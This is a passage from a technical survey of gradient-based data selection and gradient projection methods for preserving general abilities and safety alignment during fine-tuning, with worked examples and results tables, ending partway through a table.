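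A candidate's inner product with the average reference gradient is the average of its inner products with the individual gradients, so help for some examples can cancel harm to others in the score. The average gradient is also shorter when the reference gradients point in different directions, but cosine similarity does not depend on this length.

#### Several centroids

One remedy is to divide the reference set into groups and keep a separate average, or centroid, for each. LESS does this for the subtasks of a benchmark. For MMLU, it computes a centroid from five examples for each of the 57 subjects, and scores a candidate by its highest similarity to any centroid. This suits its purpose of finding data that helps with at least one subject. For protection, the lowest similarity would be more natural, because harm to any one ability counts. If the two examples above each form their own group,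 the candidate (0, 1) has cosines of 0.71 and −0.71, and the lower one shows the conflict.

If the reference examples have no labels, clustering can group them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) clusters the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses and compares each training example with the cluster centroids instead of one overall average.

Using more centroids makes the test stricter. If ten centroids pointed in unrelated directions, a random candidate would have a 50% chance of opposing each one, and only about one candidate in a thousand would oppose none. Real reference gradients overlap, so the test should reject fewer candidates than this. Adding centroids also leaves fewer examples for each, which makes each one noisier.

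#### A subspace

The other remedy is to protect the span of the reference gradients, which is every direction that can be made by combining them. Sun and colleagues build the span with the Gram–Schmidt process. They scale the first gradient to length 1, remove the second gradient's component along the first, scale what remains to length 1, and continue in the same way. If almost nothing remains of a gradient, they drop it as redundant.

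With a third parameter added, the two reference gradients become (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which span the subspace of vectors whose third entry is zero. The candidate (0, 1, 0) lies inside this subspace, while (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to it. The subspace test ignores sign, which is a drawback for data selection. A strict version would reject the candidate (1, 0, 0), which also lies inside the subspace, even though a step on it would lower the loss on both reference examples and centroids would keep it.

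Sun and colleagues compared one mixed average with two separate directions, one from helpful answers and one from truthful ones. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless replies. All scores are percentages.

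| Protected directions | SimpleQA, SFT | IFEval, SFT | HHH, SFT | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO | HHH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 88.8 |
| None | 0.8 | 57.3 | 88.3 | 1.6 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Helpful only | 1.2 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Truthful only | 3.7 | 62.9 | 87.9 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| One mixed average | 3.5 | 63.4 | 88.7 | 3.3 | 61.0 | 89.2 |
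| Two separate directions | 3.6 | 63.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 63.4 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K only | 3.4 | 60.6 | 90.4 | – | – | – |

Under DPO, two separate directions did better than the mixed average on all three tests. Under SFT, the mixed average did slightly better on IFEval and HHH. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so even the 2.4-point difference on IFEval under DPO could be chance. Gradients can cancel when averaged, but these results don't show that this matters much in practice. The gradients here may have already agreed, in which case averaging them would do little harm.

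The same experiments give clearer evidence that a stored direction goes out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed the two directions once and never refreshed them, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.0 percent under SFT and 1.5 percent under DPO, about the same as with no protection. Refreshing them every 30 steps under SFT and every 5 under DPO gave the 3.6 and 3.4 percent in the table. The stale directions did not lower the MMLU score, which was 2.1 points higher with them under DPO. The cached direction of Zhang and colleagues is subject to the same drift, although they use it to choose data rather than to alter updates.

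### Abilities outside the reference set

If an ability is missing from the reference set, it is protected only by chance. Let h be the gradient of the missing ability's loss. A filter based on g₀ can control only an update's effect along g₀, so it protects the missing ability only to the extent that h and g₀ overlap. If their cosine is 0.2, the component of h along g₀ accounts for 4 percent of h's squared length, and the filter does not limit harm through the remaining component.

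As the table shows, this overlap is hard to predict from subject matter. Protecting a direction computed from general helpful answers barely improved the SimpleQA score, but using one computed from 200 arithmetic problems raised it from 0.8 to 3.4 percent, almost as much as using one computed from truthful answers. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

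Such spillover may occur because gradients from different examples have a lot in common. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied gradients from long worked solutions to mathematical problems. In five sets of candidates, 50 directions explained 87 to 89 percent of the variation around the average gradient. They then tested whether they could tell which of five target tests a reference set represented from how it ranked the candidates. Rankings that used only the 50 dominant directions identified the right test 56 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for rankings that left out both those directions and the average gradient, and 20 percent for chance.

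If the gradients of general abilities share structure in the same way, a reference direction will partly represent what almost any example has in common, and it will protect less of what is specific to arithmetic or factual recall than you would expect from its sources. Lee and colleagues remove the shared part before comparing gradients. This raised the average on four mathematics contests from 44.9 to 45.9 percent when gradient direction alone was the score. But they wanted to improve a target ability, and removing the shared part would be risky when the goal is protection, because moving along shared directions changes the general loss too.

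### Making the gradients affordable

A full gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. One reference direction of that size is manageable, but storing gradients for 10,000 candidates would take 320 terabytes. Methods therefore compress the candidates' gradients, and must compress the reference gradients the same way to keep the two comparable.

#### LoRA and random projection

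LESS compresses gradients in two stages. Xia and colleagues first compute gradients only for the matrices that LoRA adds, which for Llama-2-7B have less than 2 percent as many parameters as the full model. They then multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) still includes these compressed gradients among the three representations of training data it compares.

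Combining a gradient's entries with random signs works because it preserves inner products on average. Take the gradients (4, 3) and (−3, 4), whose inner product is 0. With the signs (1, 1), they become 7 and 1, with a product of 7. With the signs (1, −1), they become 1 and −7, with a product of −7. The two products average to 0, the original inner product. For nearly orthogonal gradients, using 8,192 random combinations leaves a typical error of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, in the cosine, so a measured cosine of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero.

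Xia and colleagues tried feature sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 numbers. All did better than random selection, and larger sizes did better than smaller ones. Computing the features for about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new task from the stored features took less than a minute.

#### Two-sided projection and rank-1 factors

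The random matrix can be very large. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing the gradient to 1,024 numbers this way would take a matrix of about 17 billion random signs. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a two-sided projection, adopted from an earlier method called LoGRA. Each token's contribution to a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the inputs to the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A two-sided projection shrinks each vector separately before multiplying them, so it never has to form the full gradient. If both vectors shrink to 32 numbers, the result is a 32 by 32 table, and the two random matrices together hold only about 262,000 numbers.

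SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues built from LoRIF, approximates each of these 32 by 32 tables by the product of one column, u, and one row, v, called rank-1 factors. This reduces storage from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. The inner product of two compressed gradients for a layer is (u · u′)(v · v′), which can be computed without rebuilding the tables.

The approximation loses information, but Li and colleagues found that per-example gradients usually have a simple enough structure for rank-1 factors to remain useful. They also found that extra storage is better used for a larger projection than for more factors. Making the table four times as large improved their results more than using four times as many factors, even though the larger table only doubles the storage for rank-1 factors and the extra factors quadruple it.

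An average of rank-1 tables is generally not rank-1, so a single pair of factors can't represent a centroid exactly. Reddy and colleagues instead use the stored factors to compute a candidate's inner product with each example in the cluster, then average the results. This average equals the candidate's inner product with the centroid. LoRIF also corrects its scores for curvature, but Reddy and colleagues drop this correction because they need only a ranking.

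#### Only the last four blocks

SimpleLoRIF saves the most time by computing gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, but the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much computation, stops after four blocks.

Reddy and colleagues used a test on mathematics problems to choose how many blocks to use, and settled on four. They measured how well a problem's gradient similarity to the training data predicted whether the model would newly solve it after training. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a newly solved problem ranks above one that was not. Chance gives 0.5. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. This accuracy is modest, and the test measures learning rather than forgetting.

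The reported speed-up over the version that uses every block is 91.53 percent. If this means 91.53 percent less time, the shorter backward pass can't explain all of it, since removing the backward pass completely would save only about two-thirds of the time. Lower memory use makes larger batches possible, which may explain some of the rest.

With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 32 examples per second on each. LESS computed about 6 gradients per second on an A100, an older processor. It also used Llama-2-7B, while Reddy and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, which is about an eleventh the size and may account for much of the difference in speed.

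Leaving out layers is a particular problem when the goal is to find orthogonal examples. The full inner product is the sum of the inner products for every layer, so a candidate can look orthogonal in the last four blocks but conflict with the reference direction in earlier ones. Reddy and colleagues remove the top-ranked examples, and that method can tolerate some errors. A near-zero score must be more accurate to count as evidence that a candidate is harmless, because the omitted layers could easily contribute more than the score itself.

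## Scoring candidate examples against the reference direction

A selection method scores each candidate by comparing its gradient g with the reference direction g₀. The four common scores all start from the inner product of the two vectors, but they differ in how they use its sign and the length of g, so they can favour quite different examples.

### Four scores

In these formulas, ‖g‖ is the length of g.

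- **Inner product:** g₀ · g. Multiplied by −η, this is the first-order change in the reference loss derived earlier. The highest values belong to the examples that should lower the reference loss most.
- **Cosine similarity:** g₀ · g / (‖g₀‖ ‖g‖). The highest values belong to gradients that point the same way as the reference direction, however short they are.
- **Orthogonality score:** 1 − |cosine similarity|. It runs from 0 to 1, and the highest values belong to gradients at a right angle to the reference direction. It treats agreement and opposition alike.
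- **Conflict score:** −(cosine similarity). Choosing the lowest values is the same as choosing the highest cosines. Dropping every candidate with a positive conflict score removes only those that should raise the reference loss.

Zhang and colleagues define the last two. They keep candidates whose orthogonality score reaches a threshold. They use the conflict score to choose general examples for replay, that is, mixing examples of earlier abilities into the new training data.

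Five candidates show how the scores differ. The reference direction is (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Candidate | Inner product | Cosine | Orthogonality score | Conflict score | First-order change in reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.006 |
| C (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.006 |
| D (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +0.001 |
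| E (−1, 9.95) | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.010 |

B and C have the same orthogonality score, although a step on B lowers the reference loss and a step on C raises it by the same amount. A step on E raises the reference loss ten times as much as a step on D, because E's gradient is a hundred times as long, even though E looks almost orthogonal and D looks as harmful as possible. A method that keeps only two candidates would keep A and B if it used the inner product, the cosine or the conflict score. With the orthogonality score, it would keep A and E, although E is the most harmful of the five.

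### Whether length should count

Most methods divide each gradient by its norm because large gradients can otherwise dominate the scores. Xia and colleagues found that the inner product heavily favoured short answers for this reason, which led to markedly worse results. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) reports a similar problem when searching for training examples that explain a model's prediction. Inner products kept selecting examples with extremely large gradients, and cosine similarity did better.

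But both works were looking for relevant examples. When the aim is to avoid damage, gradient length matters because the damage depends on it, and real gradients vary a lot in length. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 ordinary instruction examples into three groups by gradient length. The average length was 1.35 in the lowest group and 16.77 in the highest, where answers averaged only 11.5 tokens. If one candidate from each of these two groups had the same negative cosine, a step on the one with the longer gradient would typically do about 12 times as much first-order damage. Bach and colleagues select by gradient length instead of direction, which a later section covers.

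The cosine still has some merit because it measures harm per unit of distance moved. A step on E moves the model a hundred times as far as a step on D but does only ten times as much harm. If the movement in other directions is useful learning, E may be the better choice. The comparison also depends on training settings. If the trainer capped the length of each example's gradient at 1, E would become (−0.1, 0.995) and do the same harm as D. However, trainers usually cap the average gradient of a batch instead, and E would still dominate any batch that contained it.

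### What the one-step theory recommends

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about which k examples make the general loss as low as possible after one step on them. To first order, minimizing this loss means maximizing the sum of the examples' inner products with g₀, so the best choice is the k candidates with the largest inner products.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't justify choosing orthogonal examples over aligned ones. To connect it to their scores, Zhang and colleagues write that maximising the inner product is equivalent to minimising the conflict score. This holds if all gradients have the same length, but between D and E, D is the better choice by inner product and E by conflict score. Zhang and colleagues also write that the rule selects orthogonal examples "when synergy is unavailable", meaning when no candidate has a positive inner product. The least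 harmful candidates are then those with inner products closest to zero. But when an aligned candidate such as B is available, the orthogonality score still ranks it below E.

The orthogonality score also doesn't match the paper's definition of a safe gradient. The "safety subspace" described earlier covers half of all possible directions and includes B but not E, whereas an orthogonality threshold of 0.9 would reject B and accept E.

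A more basic problem is that the theorem's objective contains only the general loss, so it doesn't reward learning the new domain. Applying it literally would mean training on whatever most resembles the reference set, which amounts to using LESS with general abilities as the target.

A more complete objective would maximise learning in the domain without raising the general loss. Suppose the gradient of the domain loss is (0, 1), so that the second entry of each candidate measures how much it contributes to domain learning. Of the five candidates, the best set of three that does not raise the general loss is A, B and C. Together they contribute 2.6 units of domain learning, and B's reduction in the general loss cancels C's increase. An orthogonality threshold of 0.9 would discard both B and C. Aligned examples are therefore valuable partly because they offset the harm from conflicting examples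 that are useful for the domain. Replay uses general examples for the same purpose.

An experiment by Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *LESSER* suggests that the advantage of aligned examples lasts beyond a single training step. They scored candidates by how closely their gradients matched those of a target task, using only the gradients of the model's output layer. They divided the candidates into ten bins by score, fine-tuned a separate model on 500 examples from each bin, and measured the loss on the target examples. For Llama-2-7B, the loss tended to rise steadily from the most similar bin to the least similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across tasks. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task.

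The targets in this result were tasks on which the models could still improve. If the target examples were a reference set, the result would favour the most aligned candidates over the orthogonal ones, but the relationship could be much weaker for well-learned abilities, whose gradients may be small.

### The case for orthogonal examples

The best argument for choosing orthogonal examples is that aligned ones may teach the model little that is new. A candidate whose gradient closely matches the reference direction mostly teaches the model what the general examples would teach it. If the training budget allows only a tenth of the candidates, it may be better to choose examples that move the model in other directions. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that orthogonal examples provide novel information.

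How much this matters depends on the cosine. A gradient of length 1 has 0.44 units of movement left for other directions if its cosine is 0.9, 0.8 units if its cosine is 0.6, like B's, and 0.995 units if its cosine is 0.1. The argument is therefore reasonable for strongly aligned candidates but gives almost no reason to prefer a cosine of 0 to one of 0.1.

An orthogonal example also may not teach the model anything. A candidate the model has already mastered might have a gradient of (0, 0.001), which gets a perfect orthogonality score but produces almost no learning. Zhang and colleagues associate novelty with a high loss on the domain task, but the score does not measure that loss.

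One could also argue that high alignment can be misleading, because the most aligned candidates may only share the wording of the reference answers. That would justify distrusting very high cosines, but not preferring values near zero.

Aligned examples have a margin for error. An orthogonal candidate is on the boundary between helping and harming, so a small error in the reference direction or a small drift during training can make it harmful. A candidate with a cosine of 0.6 would still help after the same small error or drift.

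The natural alternative is a one-sided filter, which rejects candidates with positive conflict scores and keeps the rest, including the aligned ones. To justify the orthogonality score, an experiment would have to compare the two rules with the same number of examples, similar gradient lengths and the same amount of replay. If orthogonal selection taught the domain better without causing more forgetting, that would support the claim that aligned examples waste the budget. Zhang and colleagues' ablations instead replace orthogonal selection with random selection, which tests whether the rule is better than no rule but not whether rejecting aligned examples is useful.

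### Cosines in high dimensions

Real gradients have millions or billions of entries, so almost any two unrelated gradients are nearly orthogonal. In a random vector of length 1 with n entries, the squares of the entries add up to 1, so the average square is 1/n and a typical entry has size about 1/√n. The cosine between this vector and any fixed direction is typically about the same size as one of its entries. With a million entries, that is about 0.001.

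An orthogonality threshold of 0.9 accepts every cosine from −0.1 to 0.1. Random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in absolute value, so every candidate would pass. Rejecting half of them would require a threshold of about 0.9993.

Very small cosines can matter because they can add up across examples. Suppose 10,000 candidates have gradients of length 1, each with a cosine of −0.01 with the reference direction, and are otherwise unrelated. Each has an orthogonality score of 0.99. When training averages their gradients, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.01. The parts opposed to the reference direction all point the same way, so their average keeps its length of 0.01. The average gradient therefore has a cosine of about −0.71 with the reference direction. A set of almost perfectly orthogonal examples can push the model strongly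 against the abilities it is supposed to protect, and the sign of a very small cosine may matter more than its size.

Bach and colleagues compared gradients with the direction that leads from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. The cosines across all parameters were only about 0.006, even where they found significant correlations between direction and gradient length.

#### Shared components in real gradients

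However, real examples of the same kind often push the model in a common direction, which can make their gradients' cosines much larger than those of random vectors. Lee and colleagues measured this for three kinds of training data, using the same model and 4,000 examples of each kind.

| Training data | Median answer length | Average cosine with the mean gradient | Share of squared gradient length along the mean |
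|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | 33 tokens | −0.02 | 1.6% |
| Short mathematical solutions | 159 tokens | 0.40 | 10.0% |
| Long worked solutions | 4,826 tokens | 0.71 | 43.8% |

Answer length seems to explain much of the difference. When Lee and colleagues cut a set of long solutions to their first 256 tokens, the share along the mean fell from 46 to 3 percent. The vectors that represent tokens inside language models also share components. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the cosines between these vectors are mostly positive in almost all the models it covers.

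A fixed threshold can accept a very different share of candidates from one dataset to another. If the reference set and the candidates were both long worked solutions, most candidates would have a large cosine with the reference direction, and an orthogonality threshold of 0.9 would reject nearly all of them. With short instruction examples, the same threshold might accept nearly all the candidates.

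#### Ranking instead of a threshold

One remedy is to rank the candidates and take a fixed share, such as the top tenth, so that the cutoff score adapts to the dataset. The experiment with ten bins suggests that the order of the scores is informative even if their absolute size is hard to interpret.

Ranking works less well with the orthogonality score than with the cosine. Suppose the cosines follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and compression adds an error of about 0.011, as estimated in the previous section for 8,192 random combinations. The top tenth by cosine would have values above 0.064, almost six times the error. The top tenth by orthogonality would lie within 0.006 of zero, about half the error, so the choice among nearly orthogonal candidates would depend largely on noise. The selected candidates would all still be close to orthogonal, but if the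 pool's average cosine were negative, more of them would be slightly opposed to the reference direction than slightly aligned with it.

#### Subtracting the mean gradient

Another remedy is to remove what the candidates have in common. In DeGMatch, Lee and colleagues compute the mean candidate gradient μ and subtract it from every candidate and target gradient, so the score becomes the cosine between g − μ and g₀ − μ. They then remove the 50 dominant directions mentioned in the previous section.

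Subtracting the mean did little on its own. One test replaced reference solutions from AIME, a mathematics contest, with solutions to other problems that had similar lengths and losses. If the scores depended on the contest's content, the ranking of the 30,000 candidates should have changed a lot. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.86 with raw gradients and 0.87 after subtracting the mean. Also removing the 50 main directions of variation reduced it to 0.28, while removing 50 random directions instead made no difference. Much of what the raw cosine measured was therefore common to long solutions in general, and most of this shared component was in the main directions of variation rather than the mean.

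The effect on the trained models was smaller. Centring alone accounted for about 0.4 points of the one-point gain reported earlier on mathematics contests. Sampling error is around one point on each contest, so these differences are weak evidence.

Centring is risky when the aim is protection because it can hide harm that the candidates share. Let the reference direction be (1, 0) and the candidates (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both candidates have a cosine of −0.71 with the reference direction, so a step on either would raise the reference loss. Subtracting their mean, (−1, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the reference direction into (2, 0). Both candidates now look orthogonal to it because the subtraction removed the harmful component they share. Centring can help compare candidates with each other, but only the raw inner product shows whether a step on one of them should raise or lower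 the reference loss.

Removing the shared part may also make the ranking less stable. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that once the common bias in a set of vectors is gone, their cosines cluster around zero and small amounts of noise can change their order. The paper studies vectors used for document search, but the geometry is the same for gradients.

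#### Keeping only the relevant parameters

A third remedy is to compute the cosine over only parameters that matter for the ability in question. Bach and colleagues used the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most in a given part of the model. For one matrix in the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, this raised the average cosine for examples with long gradients from 0.029 to 0.119.

The larger cosines are easier to read but not clearly more informative. The correlation between cosine and gradient length fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Part of the increase in cosine may come from using fewer entries, since two random vectors with 1,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The full matrix has hundreds of times as many entries, so its typical random cosine would be below 0.002, which makes the original 0.029 the stronger signal relative to chance.

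*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives better evidence that some parameters carry more information than others. It used gradient cosines to match a rewritten training example to its original among five similar candidates. When another model had paraphrased the whole example, the full gradient found the original 99.3 percent of the time. When the model under study had written a new answer to a paraphrased question, accuracy fell to 21.8 percent, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. Gradients from only one type of weight matrix sometimes did better, averaging up to 25.6 percent, and a subset chosen step by step for its accuracy outperformed both the full gradient and a random projection.

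Recognising related examples is a different task from detecting harm, though. Like the last-four-blocks shortcut, a score computed on any subset of parameters misses conflict in the parameters left out.

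## Projecting updates instead of choosing examples

A selection method must keep or drop a whole example, even if only part of its gradient is harmful. Gradient projection can separate the parts by removing the component of each training update that lies along protected directions. The idea behind gradient selection came from projection methods. Zhang and colleagues applied it to choosing data instead of to the optimizer because they considered projecting during training to require too many computing resources.

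With one protected direction g₀, the projected gradient is

g̃ = g − (g · g₀ / ‖g₀‖²) g₀

If g is (−0.6, 0.8) and g₀ is (1, 0), their inner product is −0.6, so the formula adds 0.6 to the first entry of g and gives (0, 0.8). A step along this projected gradient leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order. Projection methods differ in which directions they protect, when they project and how often they recompute the directions.

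### Gradient Episodic Memory and A-GEM

Most early projection methods were for continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced GEM, which stores some examples from each finished task. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the new batch.
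2. For every earlier task k, compute the gradient gₖ of the loss on its stored examples at the current parameters.
3. If no inner product g · gₖ is negative, take an ordinary step on g.
4. Otherwise, find the vector closest to g whose inner product with every gₖ is zero or positive, and step on that instead.

The fourth step is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. An equivalent form has only one unknown per earlier task, so it is quick to solve even for a large network. The slow part is computing a gradient for every earlier task at every step.

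Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, a small network averaged 86 percent accuracy with GEM, 55 percent with elastic weight consolidation and 53 percent with ordinary training. GEM took 135 seconds and ordinary training took 11.

In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) replaced the separate constraints with a single one. At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes its average gradient. It applies the projection formula only if g has a negative inner product with this average. Gradient selection uses the same kind of average as its reference direction, but A-GEM recomputes it at every step.

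Averaging the old tasks' gradients can hide harm to one task, as it does in selection. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0), and the new gradient is again (−0.6, 0.8). A-GEM changes the new gradient to (0, 0.8), which lowers the first task's loss and raises the second's by the same amount. GEM changes it to (0.1, 0.1), which slightly lowers the first task's loss and leaves the second's unchanged. However, protecting every task separately can nearly stop the model from learning. Here, GEM's step makes only 2 percent as much progress on the new example as an ordinary step would, compared with 64 percent for A-GEM.

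A-GEM and GEM had similar average accuracy on a series of image-classification tasks, at 62.3 and 61.2 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for ordinary training. The largest drop on any single task was 5 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM on the stored examples, but 14 and 15 on new test images, so GEM's stricter protection barely extended beyond the examples it had stored. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but the training times they report for these tasks are 449 seconds for A-GEM and 5,238 for GEM, a factor of about 12.

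### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) protect the network's predictions instead of its loss. At the end of a task, their method takes a sample of examples and computes the gradient of each one's correct-class logit, the raw score that the classifier gives that class before converting scores to probabilities. It uses the Gram–Schmidt process to turn these gradients into orthogonal directions, which it stores. During later tasks, it removes every new gradient's components along these directions, whether they would help or harm the old task.

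Logit gradients are useful for abilities the model has learned well. The loss gradient is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by the model's error for that class. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the errors are at most 0.001 and the loss gradient almost vanishes, but the logit gradients can still be large.

Protecting logits also limits the damage from curvature. One part of the curvature term comes from first-order changes in the outputs, so it is zero if an update leaves every logit unchanged to first order. The other part is multiplied by the model's errors, so it is small for examples the model fits well. Orthogonal Gradient Descent gets only some of this benefit, because it stores the gradient of only one logit per example, and only for a sample of the examples.

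The method does not keep old data, which helps privacy but means it can't recompute its directions as the parameters change. Farajtabar and colleagues found that it worked less well with large learning rates. They trained a network on five digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Accuracy on the first task ended at 79.5 percent with their method, 85.5 percent with A-GEM and 60.6 percent with ordinary training. A-GEM's use of fresh gradients may explain its advantage on the first task, since the two methods were close on the other four.

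Storage is another obstacle for language models, since 200 full gradients for an eight-billion-parameter model would take 6.4 terabytes. *FOGO* (2026) uses random projection to store past update directions in compressed form.

### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, studied models that learn several tasks at once. Their method, PCGrad, compares the tasks' gradients in pairs. If two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each the part that lies along the other. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. It then adds all the gradients together.

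Let the two tasks' gradients be (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). PCGrad turns them into (0, 0.8) and (0.64, 0.48), which add up to (0.64, 1.28). Without PCGrad the sum would be (0.4, 0.8), which is shorter but points in the same direction. With two tasks, PCGrad changes the direction of the step only if the gradients differ in length, in which case it gives more weight to the shorter gradient.

This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation of why conflict matters. They write that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high, but not by themselves, since their average still points downhill on the combined loss. Their proof that a PCGrad step can beat an ordinary one assumes all three conditions and a large enough learning rate. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad works well only if it goes through the tasks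 in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

### Projection in language models

#### SafeGrad

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to fine-tuning services, where a customer's data may include harmful examples that undo the model's safety training. The method, SafeGrad, computes two gradients at each step: one from the customer's data, and an alignment gradient from a small set of harmful requests. The loss for the alignment gradient measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient as A-GEM would. It then adds the alignment gradient, so every step also includes some replay.

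Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly from a sentiment-classification task, and varied the share of harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

| Harmful share of training data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
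| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's average accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much of this protection comes from the projection. With a quarter of the data harmful, the cosine between the two gradients was −0.05. If they were equally long, the customer's gradient would cancel 5 percent of the alignment gradient's effect, and projecting it would make little difference. It would cancel the whole effect if it were 20 times as long as the alignment gradient. It could plausibly be that much longer early in training, because the alignment loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

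Yi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples, the alignment loss and its weight in their ablations, but kept the projection in all of them. The choice of loss mattered a lot. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 percent when the loss compared output probabilities and 31.5 percent when the model trained on the safe responses.

#### OGPSA

OGPSA, the method of Sun and colleagues discussed earlier, reverses these roles by training for safety while protecting directions that represent general abilities. It removes a gradient's components along those directions, whatever their sign. If the protected direction is (1, 0), OGPSA turns both (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), whereas A-GEM would leave the second gradient unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining direction lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the reference losses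 unchanged to first order.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO training on safety data. StrongReject and WildChat are safety tests, and higher scores are better on all five tests.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 0.3 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples mixed in | 57.3 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
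| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Projection recovered most of the 26 points that ordinary DPO lost on IFEval, but its StrongReject result was about 12 points worse. Replay preserved general abilities about as well, but the model learned almost nothing from the safety data. The replay run used equal numbers of general and safety examples, so a smaller share of general examples might have given a better compromise.

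Sun and colleagues summarise each run by averaging the percentage changes from the original model over ten tests. This average gives a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under supervised fine-tuning, projection raised the average from 33.9 to 39.1 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The increase comes entirely from SimpleQA, where no score in this comparison is above 4 percent. Without that test, projection would have lowered the average from 46.2 to 42.5. The individual scores are better evidence, and Sun and colleagues also advise using them.

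#### CrispEdit

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) projects updates using the curvature of the reference loss instead of its slope. The method is designed for model editing, which changes specific facts in a trained model while leaving its other behaviour alone. It removes the part of each update along directions where the reference loss curves sharply. In the earlier valley example, where the loss is ½(x² + 100y²), it would block movement in y and allow movement in x. It would therefore block the candidate (0, 1), which an orthogonality test accepts, and allow (−1, 0), which the test rejects.

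For one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. CrispEdit approximates it with K-FAC, which needs only two tables of 4,096 by 4,096. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. Each table yields a set of patterns, each with a strength. When an input pattern is paired with an output pattern, the curvature along that pair is roughly the product of their strengths. At every training step, the method rewrites the gradient in terms of these pairs, sets the entries for high-curvature pairs to zero and converts the result back.

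Ikram and colleagues computed the tables once from Wikipedia text, then made 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first column shows how often the edited model answered questions about the edited facts acceptably. AlphaEdit, an earlier method, restricts updates based on the inputs a layer receives.

| Method | Edited facts | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
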